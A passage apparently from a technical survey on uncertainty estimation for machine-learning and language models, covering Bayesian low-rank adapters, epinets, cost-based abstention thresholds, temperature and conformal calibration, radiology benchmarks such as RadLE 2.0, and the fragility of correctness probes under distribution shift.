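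Researchers have since looked for ways to get the benefits of an ensemble while training much less of the model. Most build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The original weights are frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original model, but the adapter changes the model's answers while it is attached.

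Ordinary training gives one value for each adapter weight. A Bayesian adapter instead has a probability distribution over its weights. The system draws several sets of weights from this distribution and averages the resulting predictions. *BaRA* (2026) reviews several ways to get the distribution. The Laplace approximation fits it around an adapter after training. BLoB learns the average and the spread of the weights during fine-tuning. A contextual version makes the spread depend on the input.

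Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, put the uncertainty somewhere simpler. A rank-8 adapter is the sum of eight components, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. Their method, DALorRA, gives each component a random switch:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad P(z_j = 1) = q_j$$

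Training learns the probabilities $q_j$ together with the adapter by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(\text{data} \mid A, B, z)\right] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term rewards fitting the labels, and the second is a penalty that grows as the switch probabilities move away from a preset value $p_0$. To make a prediction, the system draws ten sets of switches and averages the ten results. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the switches add 520 parameters to an adapter that already has 4.5 million.

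Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned that model on elementary science questions and tested it on other exams. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percent.

| Adapter | Questions like the training set | Harder school science | College chemistry | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 14.5 | 32.5 | 38.4 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8.2 | 11.4 | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.9 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
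| BLoB | 3.4 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| DALorRA | 3.1 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 15.5 |

All the Bayesian adapters here improved on ordinary LoRA, and accuracy stayed about the same on familiar questions. On college subjects, every adapter in the table still had an error of at least 12%. Some of that may be chance, since each college test has only about 100 questions.

Lowering every confidence would also reduce an overconfident model's calibration error, without improving the ranking of its answers. Temperature scaling does this with almost no compute, but the main comparison leaves it out. Zhang and colleagues reported AUROCs for trivia questions with free-form answers, where DALorRA scored 0.821 and BLoB 0.819. Without a result for ordinary LoRA, those figures don't show how much either method gained from being Bayesian.

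Training DALorRA took 28–40% less time than training an ordinary adapter, but evaluating it took six to eight times as long because it makes ten predictions. Evaluating BLoB took about ten times as long as evaluating an ordinary adapter. A builder can avoid the delay by setting each switch to its average value and running the model once. Zhang and colleagues report that calibration stays competitive, but a single run provides no disagreement between predictions to measure.

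Two other studies make stronger claims. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting calibration error by 84% in the best case on language models with 7 to 30 billion weights, for about 1.2 times the training cost of ordinary LoRA. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) lets the noise in the adapter depend on the input, and reports that this improved accuracy as well as calibration. Its uncertainty estimates also followed the model's errors more closely than those of an ensemble of ordinary adapters when predicting an electronic property of porous crystals.

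### Epinets and a head that leaves the answer alone

Epinets, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2021, can leave the whole base model frozen. An epinet is a small network that takes the model's hidden state and a random vector $z$, and adds a correction to the logits:

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(h(x), z)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ denotes the base model's logits. Each draw of $z$ acts as one ensemble member, so the system runs the large model once and the small network many times.

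Part of the epinet is a fixed random network, which produces a different correction for each $z$. The trainable part learns to cancel these corrections where there are training examples. Elsewhere it has no data to learn from, so the corrections may remain and make the outputs vary with $z$. Like the Gaussian process, the epinet can't distinguish a coyote from a husky if their hidden states are the same.

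Changing a classifier's probabilities is not always desirable. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) trained a small head on a frozen vision transformer to predict which images would cause the transformer's largest losses. The head does not change the classifier's probabilities or accuracy. Because the transformer was frozen, they could store its features once, which cut the training time for a large version from 18 days to under two and a half hours on one processor.

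They also tested the head on 12 image collections it had not trained on. On the best three, its AUROC for detecting errors was between 0.74 and 0.76, compared with 0.79 on the pretraining collection. The head mostly detected ambiguous or degraded images and did not give higher scores just because a collection was new. It would be more likely to flag the dog in fog than a sharp photograph of a coyote.

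### Separate adapters for separate failures

In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) responded to the conflict between OOD detection and failure prediction by training one low-rank adapter for covariate shift and another for semantic shift, then combining the two. They trained only the matrix $B$ in each adapter, keeping the pretrained model and the random matrix $A$ frozen.

One adapter learns from distorted copies of the training images, with a penalty if the model's probabilities differ between copies. The other learns from a collection of foreign images, on which it should spread the probability evenly over all the classes. If the adapters share the same $A$, combining them amounts to a weighted average:

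$$\Delta W = \left[(1-\alpha)\,B_{\text{covariate}} + \alpha\,B_{\text{semantic}}\right]A$$

A driving system could use a low $\alpha$ in bad weather, when objects are familiar but hard to see, and a high $\alpha$ in the countryside, where it may encounter animals it has no category for. Changing $\alpha$ requires no retraining, but someone still has to know which kind of shift to expect and choose foreign images that resemble it. Zhu and Zhang report strong results, including on the small image classifier ResNet-18, but results on a network that small may not hold for a large model.

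Another approach changes fine-tuning instead of adding a layer. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* (2025) uses a prior, which is a preference for some weights over others, set before training begins. This prior favours weights that make the model uncertain about inputs that differ meaningfully from the training data. The paper reports better calibration, selective prediction and detection of new classes on image and text classification. The method works by changing weights during fine-tuning, so a builder who has to leave the whole model unchanged can't use it.

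### How far this reaches current large models

Builders have added uncertainty estimates to models with tens of billions of weights. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, the size of the largest vision model with built-in uncertainty estimates rose from 1 billion weights to 22 billion within a year of Plex. Lin and colleagues applied Bayesian adapters to language models with up to 30 billion weights. These are still modest sizes for language models, and outside builders cannot add such layers to closed commercial models.

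Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each input activates only part of the network. Tran and colleagues tested an early version for images and found that its uncertainty estimates scored slightly lower than an ordinary transformer's (91.97 against 92.71 out of 100), mainly because it was less well calibrated. An efficient ensemble built into the same design raised the score to 92.77. The difference is small, but an uncertainty layer that works on one architecture still needs testing on others.

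A larger gap is long answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly questions with a fixed set of answers, for which averaging ten predictions is simple. If a model writes a paragraph, the system must either run ten versions together and average their probabilities at every token, or let each version write its own paragraph and compare the results. The second option takes about as much computation as the agreement scores, which need no new layer. But it could catch errors that resampling one model misses, if the versions make different mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two methods on errors that the original model repeats every time.

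## Setting the threshold for abstaining

Probes, out-of-distribution detectors and uncertainty layers each output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system withholds its answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm mistakes would do, so two systems with the same model and scoring method may need different thresholds.

### What a mistake costs

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong. A wrong answer costs $C_{\text{error}}$, and abstaining costs $C_{\text{abstain}}$, usually because a person has to answer instead. If right answers cost nothing, giving the answer costs $p\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average. The system should therefore abstain when

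$$p\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{abstain}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{abstain}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose the dog assistant answers questions about medication. A wrong answer costs \$200 on average in extra treatment, and passing the question to a vet costs \$10, so the threshold is 5%. If an answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, its expected cost is \$16, and the question should go to the vet. At 3%, the expected cost is \$6, and the assistant should answer. The cost of abstaining also has to include the vet's mistakes. If the vet is wrong on 2% of these questions, abstaining costs \$14 and the threshold rises to 7%.

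Exam scoring sets the same kind of threshold. In the earlier guessing example, the three-point penalty makes a blank the better choice when the chance of error is above 25%. The Spanish entrance exam for medical residents has a lighter penalty. According to *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), this scoring can be used to test whether a model can identify the questions it would answer worse than chance.

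### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule only works if $p$ is close to the true error rate, and raw confidences often aren't. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The builder chooses the $T$ that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on labelled examples kept out of training. A value above 1 lowers the confidence. With $T = 2$, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 instead of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

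A single constant $T$ can correct a classifier that is overconfident throughout, but not one that is overconfident on terriers and underconfident on huskies, because both breeds get the same $T$. It never changes which breed comes first, so accuracy stays the same. With three or more classes, it can slightly change how photographs rank by confidence. For example, logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a top-class probability of 0.91, and logits of 2, 0 and −10 give 0.88. At $T = 2$ these fall to 0.69 and 0.73, so the second photograph now ranks higher.

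Platt scaling is the two-parameter correction that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier needed, written here for any score $s$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

The score can be a quantity other than a probability, such as a distance or an entropy. Suppose the fit to semantic entropy gives $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1.5$. An answer with an entropy of 0.97 bits then has a 61% chance of being wrong, and one with zero entropy has an 18% chance.

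Neither method can distinguish wrong answers from right ones with the same score. The 18% is an average over all answers with zero entropy, including errors the model repeats every time. Since entropy can't be lower than zero, an assistant with a 5% threshold would send every medication question to the vet. That would be correct given this score, and only a better score would change the decision.

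### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

A builder who doesn't know the costs can set a limit $\alpha$ on the error rate instead, and look for the threshold $\tau$ that keeps the most answers within it:

$$C_\alpha = \max_\tau \{\text{coverage}(\tau) : \text{error rate}(\tau) \le \alpha\}$$

A suitable threshold may not exist. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight vision-language models with public weights whether slices of brain scans showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. The researchers tried every threshold after seeing which answers were right, which no real system can do.

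On the patients' slices, no threshold kept the error rate to 5% for any of the eight models. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers on 24.4% of the slices, and none of the others could keep theirs on more than 2.5%. The reference answers came from outlines of the tumours and treated areas, and no radiologist read each slice separately, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable. But when the researchers retested four of the models using only slices with large lesions or slices well away from any lesion, no threshold met the 5% limit there either.

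Stated confidence failed because it mostly reflected which answer the model gave. Across both groups, Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. With a 20% error limit, accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence kept 51.9% of the patients' slices, compared with 48.3% for the best confidence threshold. Recalibration would not help, because rescaling a single stated confidence leaves the slices ranked in the same order.

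The right threshold also depends on how common each kind of case is. About 70% of the patients' slices contained a marked abnormality, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% had contained one, 81% of its "yes" answers would have been wrong, even if the model were no better or worse at recognising either kind of slice. Validating on healthy people alone would be misleading here. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on the volunteers without deferring any slices, because it rarely reported a tumour, but it missed 58% of the abnormal slices.

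### How much a test sample can prove

Suppose the builder does find a threshold, and ten of the 500 answers it accepts in a test are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate $u$ at which ten or fewer errors would occur only one time in twenty:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{500}{k} u^k (1-u)^{500-k} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 3.4%, so a builder who has promised an error rate below 3% can't yet claim to have achieved it, even though the test result looks well below that.

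Showing that an error rate is low takes a large sample. Even with no errors, it takes 299 accepted answers to bring the bound below 1%. If the threshold accepts 24.4% of inputs, as Gemma-4-12B's did at the 10% limit, the builder would have to label about 1,225 inputs to get 299 accepted answers.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But slices from the same patient are likely to be wrong together, so 500 slices from 50 patients provide less evidence than 500 slices from 500 patients.

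The 3.4% bound also assumes that the builder fixed the threshold before looking at these 500 answers. If the builder tries twenty thresholds and reports the best, the result is partly luck, and the true error rate may be above 3.4% more often than one time in twenty. The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers and measure the error rate on another. If there are too few answers to split, the builder can calculate a stricter bound for each of the twenty thresholds, with at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. Ten errors in 500 then give an upper bound of about 4.5%.

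Gemma-4-12B's 24.4% is 294 slices. If 29 of those were wrong, just within the 10% limit, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 13%, even if the threshold had been fixed in advance. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore describe such figures as the best result in their sample, not a guarantee for new scans.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that is large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For the breed classifier and a 10% error target, the steps are:

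1. Collect 999 labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration examples.
2. Score each photograph by how badly the classifier did on the right label. A common score is one minus the probability it gave to the correct breed.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ examples and an error target $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
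4. For each new photograph, include every breed whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 900th score is 0.80, the set contains every breed with a probability of at least 0.20. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the set contains one breed. If the probabilities were 0.48 for husky, 0.42 for malamute and 0.10 for beagle, the set would contain husky and malamute.

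The reason for the 900th score is a simple counting argument. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its correct breed is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 900 places with a probability of 90%, and then the correct breed is in the set. Written out for the set $C$, the guarantee is

$$P\left(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

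Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor one will produce large prediction sets.

The guarantee is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. Suppose nine-tenths of the photographs show common breeds. If the prediction sets contain the right breed for 95% of those photographs but for only 45% of the photographs of rare breeds, the overall figure is still 90%. An unlucky calibration set can also give a threshold that is slightly too low. With 999 calibration examples, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer will usually be between 88% and 92%.

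A builder could have the system answer when the set holds only one breed and ask a person otherwise. The 10% target would not apply to the answers the system gives. Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs get a set of one breed. The 100 sets that miss the right breed could all be among those 500, and then 20% of the system's answers would be wrong. To limit errors among the answers it gives, the builder still needs a separate test and a bound like the one for ten errors in 500.

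### When calibration and use differ

The guarantee can fail without any change in the data. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the models and questions the same and varied only the temperature and the quantisation, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. Operators often change both settings, for instance using fewer bits to save memory.

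One study tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, with a target of 90% of answer sets containing the right answer. In use, the models always ran with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. When calibration used the same settings, 90.2% of the sets contained the right answer. When calibration used any of eleven other combinations of settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%.

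For example, suppose the three breeds have logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the correct breed is the one with 3. At a temperature of 2, its probability is 0.245 and its score is 0.755, which is below a threshold of 0.80, so the set contains it. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 0.018 and its score is 0.982, so the same threshold excludes it. Applying temperature scaling after finding the conformal threshold would cause the same problem, so the scaling has to come first.

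The effect of a mismatch varied across models and datasets, and some combinations produced sets that contained the right answer more often than the target. As one remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser tested calibrating under every setting that might occur and using the highest of the thresholds. This restores the guarantee for each of those settings but makes the sets larger.

If the questions themselves change, the builder can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new questions. Suppose 900 of the 999 calibration questions were about breeds and 99 about diseases, but users ask about the two equally often. Each disease question should then count about nine times as much as each breed question. The threshold becomes the smallest $q$ for which

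$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j + \lambda} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $S_i$ is the score of calibration example $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ is the weight for the new question. Setting all of the weights to 1 gives the 900th score again. This correction assumes that only the mix of questions has changed, and that the same question still has the same right answer.

Real prompts don't fall into two clear topics, so *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weights. The method converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. A calibration prompt that the classifier mistakes for a new one gets a high weight. The builder doesn't need to label the new prompts but has to collect a batch of them first.

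Under the older weighted method, a very unusual prompt could itself receive nearly all the weight. No threshold would then satisfy the formula, and the set would have to include every possible answer, making it valid but useless. Lin and colleagues avoid this by setting $\lambda$ to the largest weight among the calibration examples. They report that on MMLU the share of sets containing the right answer stayed closer to the target than with standard conformal prediction, especially when the subjects differed greatly. The method still needs some calibration questions that resemble the new ones, because we can't learn how often the model errs on questions about surgery by reweighting questions about breeds.

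### Conformal methods for free text

Listing every possible answer works for identifying breeds and for multiple-choice questions, but not when the answer is a paragraph. One approach is to sample answers until the set is likely to contain an acceptable one. Another, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, is to remove doubtful claims from a single answer.

To calibrate the filter, the builder splits each of 999 generated answers into separate claims, labels each claim true or false, and gives it a confidence score. The builder then records the highest score among each answer's false claims, because the filter has to delete everything up to that score to leave only true claims. The 900th smallest of the recorded scores becomes the threshold. In use, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below it. On average, at least 90% of the filtered answers will then contain no false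 claims, provided that the new questions are exchangeable with those used for calibration.

An answer with no claims left counts as free of errors, so the guarantee does not ensure that the remaining text is useful. If some of the model's false claims have very high confidence, the threshold will be high and the filter will delete many true claims too, which in an extreme case could reduce a thirty-claim biography to a name and a nationality.

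A single threshold can also be too strict for easy questions and too lenient for hard ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares an adaptive version with the original method, including on long answers from Mistral 7B. The target for those answers was 80%, which allows one in five to fail. That failure rate may be acceptable for a first draft, but it is too high for advice about medication.

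### Radiology's Last Exam

RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, tests whether models can abstain on their own. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built it from 200 radiology cases and ran 16 models on them. For each case, a model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, an incorrect one at high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The lab has announced a full paper, but for now the results come from The Decoder's article *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

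Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. These numbers are not accuracies. With 200 cases, full points come to ten per case, so a model that is right with probability $a$ expects

$$10a - 10(1 - a) = 20a - 10$$

points from answering at high confidence. Someone who answered every case that way would need to be right on about 75% of them to match the radiologists. Under this rule it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is a lenient standard for medicine, where a confident misdiagnosis can do far more harm than a referral.

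Accuracy alone has improved quickly. On the 50 cases in the first version of RadLE, the best model in September 2025 was right on 30%, compared with 83% for radiologists. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's model was right on 51% through its web interface and 57% through its API. Gemini 3.0 Pro was also the most accurate of the 16 models on RadLE 2.0, and The Decoder describes the strongest models as nearly level with the radiologists in accuracy.

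Yet Gemini 3 Pro led neither the main score nor the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles itself, and whether it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at that. Accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", whereas the handover index depends on which cases a model abstains on. Two invented models show how far apart the measures can be, if both give all their diagnoses at high confidence:

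| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 |
| Abstains on 90 cases | 95 | 15 | 90 | 47.5% | 800 |

The second model gives up 25 right diagnoses to avoid 65 wrong ones. According to the CRASH Lab, several of the real models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often, particularly the medical models and those with public weights, which answered nearly every case.

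The brain scans are a similar example, and their individual results are available. Qwen3.6-27B was the most accurate of the eight models on the patients' slices, at 66.3%, but no confidence threshold kept its error rate to 10%. Only Gemma-4-12B could answer on a substantial share of slices within that limit. Yet *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), an earlier audit of six models on a wider set of questions about brain scans, found that Gemma-4-12B's average confidence when wrong was 0.968, the highest of the six. A threshold can still work at that level if enough right answers score slightly higher than the wrong ones.

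A model may also do well at handing over cases more because it is cautious than because it knows when it is likely to be wrong. Meta had recently cut Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers by nearly half, because the model declined to answer more often. Under RadLE's scoring, a model that is always highly confident but right on fewer than half of the cases would gain points by abstaining at random. The result of escalating every patient is therefore a useful reference point, and *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark for deciding which patients need urgent care, includes it. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, scored below that reference point.

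## Testing the add-on on data unlike its training data

The error rate that a builder measures at a threshold applies only to inputs like those in the test. When the inputs change, a trained score may stop tracking errors even if the model still answers well, because the add-on learned from far less data than the model did. Developers pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens, whereas a builder may fit a probe to a couple of thousand labelled answers. Suppose the dog assistant's probe learned from questions about breeds and feeding, and a customer asks about a kennel's boarding contract. The model may answer well because its pretraining text probably included many contracts, but the probe's output may be meaningless because its training set included none.

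When a probe is trained on few examples, many different patterns fit the labels. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that good results on data like its training data do not show whether a probe has learned the intended property or something correlated with it.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade essays by language learners, using nine collections in seven languages. Average agreement with the recorded grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, and 0.379 when they came from a collection left out of training. A baseline that used only the lengths of the essays, sentences and words trailed the probes by 0.141 in the first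 test and by only 0.043 in the second. Each collection had its own exam questions and mix of grades, so a probe could do well in the first test by recognising which collection an essay came from.

### A protocol for shift tests

For the dog assistant, a series of tests could go from small changes to large ones:

1. Test on new questions about the training topics. This gives the score to compare the others with.
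2. Hold out a topic, for example by training on breeds and feeding and testing on diseases. Repeat this for each topic, since one may be unusually easy.
3. Keep the topics and change the source, for example from quiz questions to messages from owners.
4. Change the task, for example from answering questions to summarising a vet's report.
5. Change the answer length by asking for a paragraph instead of a few words. Keeping the questions the same separates the effect of length from that of topic.
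6. Combine several changes, as real use often will.

At each step, the builder should score the same answers with sequence probability, which needs no training, and refit the probe from several random starting points. The builder should also keep the threshold from the first step. If the probe's estimated risk rose by ten percentage points for every summary, AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) would stay the same, but an assistant with a 5% risk threshold would send every summary to a person.

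### ProbeDrift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions fixed and varies the probe's training data. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with 1,800 labelled answers per probe in the main tests.

Three of the test sets have short answers, averaging about two words, and three have long ones, averaging about 37. The researchers graded the answers with AlignScore, a trained model that rates from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with a reference. The table shows the PRR for Llama's short answers. A PRR of 1 means a perfect signal, and 0 means chance. SAPLMA is the small network that Azaria and Mitchell trained on hidden states, and the uncertainty head is a one-layer version of Shelmanov and colleagues' module, which uses attention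 weights and token probabilities.

| Training data | SAPLMA, middle layer | SAPLMA, last layer | Uncertainty head | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, with questions and summaries | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other question set (medical) | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Three sets of summaries | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
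| One set of summaries (of chats) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

On familiar data, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability by only 0.06, and by 0.01 when the researchers graded by exact match instead. On Gemma, it trailed even on familiar data, at 0.58 against 0.64. Leaving one dataset out of training, the smallest shift in the table, dropped the probe well below sequence probability on both models. Of 11 trained methods and variants, only one beat sequence probability on unfamiliar short answers, by 0.02 in one setting on one model.

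Sequence probability has a constant average score of 0.57 because it uses no training data and the test answers are the same in every row. The constant score therefore doesn't show that the method is immune to distribution shift. Its scores on the three datasets in that average ranged from 0.45 to 0.69.

The rows also don't rank cleanly by how far the training data is from the test data. Stacey and colleagues list the medical question set as a smaller shift than the summaries, but the probe did worst after training on the medical questions. Most of that result comes from CoQA, a set of questions about a passage in the prompt. The probe scored 0.03 on CoQA after training on medical questions and 0.33 after training on the three sets of summaries. Summarising also starts from a passage in the prompt, so it may be the closer match to CoQA even though it is nominally a different task. Stacey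 and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in topic, difficulty and answer length, so a builder can't tell from the table which change lowered the scores.

Results were worse for long answers. The middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.32 on familiar data with both models. When one dataset was left out of training, its PRR fell to 0.03 on Llama and 0.01 on Gemma, and it never exceeded 0.12 under larger shifts. Sequence probability did no better, at −0.01 and −0.10. Eight other untrained scores, including semantic entropy and several agreement scores, averaged at most 0.10.

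Probes trained and tested on the same dataset showed that the hidden states still contained some information about correctness, but the relation between the two differed between datasets. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the researchers looked for directions in the hidden states that tracked the grades. Predictions from directions fitted to PubMedQA's own training answers had a correlation of 0.35 with the grades of new answers, compared with −0.07 for directions fitted to other datasets. A builder whose system writes long answers therefore needs labelled answers from the intended use, since only those gave a useful signal under this grading.

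### Design choices that matter under shift

Some choices that barely affect a probe's performance on data like its training data have a large effect on unfamiliar data. The table shows the PRR averaged over six models and three test sets.

| Hidden states that the probe uses | Familiar data | One dataset left out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
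| Last layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The designs' scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 on validation questions similar to the training data, a gap that a builder might reasonably ignore. On a different task, the first design scored more than twice as high as either of the others. The middle layer also did better when Azaria and Mitchell held out whole topics from training.

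The middle layer is a sensible starting point, but the best layer still varies. With Qwen-2.5-3B, a later layer did better in every setting. *KA2L* (2026) reports that its probe generally improved with depth, including on Llama-3.1-8B. In the tests on learners' essays, no layer was reliably best once a collection was held out. A builder should therefore confirm the choice on a dataset that the probe did not train on.

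The probe's architecture mattered less. With one dataset left out, small networks of two to five layers and transformer probes all scored within 0.07 of each other. Linear probes were more sensitive to the fitting method. On a different task, a linear probe trained step by step scored 0.26, and one solved for directly scored 0.05. First compressing the hidden states to the directions in which they varied most raised the second score to 0.16. This fits *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that raw hidden states are hard to beat on familiar data but structured and compressed features hold up better when the data changes.

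Most of the evidence in these comparisons comes from models with eight or nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The training sets were also small, although quadrupling the training data on Llama raised the different-task PRR only from 0.30 to 0.32. Doubling it lowered the PRR to 0.17, which suggests that chance plays a large part.

The main results also come from a single random seed for each probe. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the Llama tests with five seeds, the middle-layer probe averaged 0.22 on a different task, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.30 in the single-seed run. On one dataset, the last-layer probe averaged −0.02, compared with −0.33 before. The overall fall on unfamiliar data is far larger than this variation, but a difference of 0.05 between two probes on such data is weak evidence that one is better.

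### How the grading rule changes the result

Part of the collapse on long answers may come from the grading. Stacey and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5 as the judge, in place of AlignScore. On short answers at the furthest shift, the PRR of the middle-layer probe was then 0.45 instead of 0.32. On PubMedQA, they changed the grader in training, in testing or in both:

| Grader for training | Grader for testing | Familiar data | One dataset left out | Different task |
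|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Taken alone, the last row suggests that probes can transfer to long answers, but the first suggests that they mostly can't. In the third row, a probe trained on GPT-5's labels was useless when AlignScore graded the answers, even on familiar questions, which shows that the two graders disagree about which answers are good.

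AlignScore has a weakness here, because it gave low scores to the PubMedQA answers in which Llama wrote only "yes" or "no" without an explanation. GPT-5 may be the better grader, but if it is used for both training and testing, a probe could score well by learning GPT-5's preferences. One of the researchers compared both graders with their own judgement on 50 pairs of summaries. Agreement was 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for AlignScore, where 1 is perfect, but with so few pairs the uncertainty ranges overlap. The evidence that probes fail under shift is therefore weaker for long answers than for short ones, where the graders mostly agree.

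### Giving the probe less weight on unfamiliar inputs

Since the probe does better on familiar data and sequence probability does better elsewhere, a system can switch between them. Stacey and colleagues call their version Hybrid Back-Off. For each new answer, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from the training data and ranks this among the distances of the training examples. The rank $R$ runs from 0 (closer than all of them) to 1 (farther than all of them), and determines the weight $w$ of sequence probability:

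$$w = \begin{cases} R + 0.5 & \text{if } R \le 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } R > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

$$u = w\,u_{\text{sequence}} + (1 - w)\,u_{\text{probe}}$$

Each $u$ is an answer's rank by risk among all answers, again scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer is farther away than a quarter of the training examples, so $w$ is 0.75. If sequence probability puts its risk at 0.3 and the probe puts it at 0.9, the combined risk is 0.45. If the answer were farther away than most of the training examples, the probe would have no influence and the combined risk would be 0.3.

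The probe has little influence even on familiar data. If new answers are spread over the same distances as the training examples, the probe contributes nothing to half of them, and its average weight is one-eighth. It still helped with short answers on Llama, where the combination had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data, compared with 0.63 for the probe and 0.57 for sequence probability. With one dataset left out, the combination scored 0.61. In the three settings with larger shifts, it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, which by then had nearly all the weight. Switching off a bad probe is a useful protection for the system, but it doesn't make the probe more robust.

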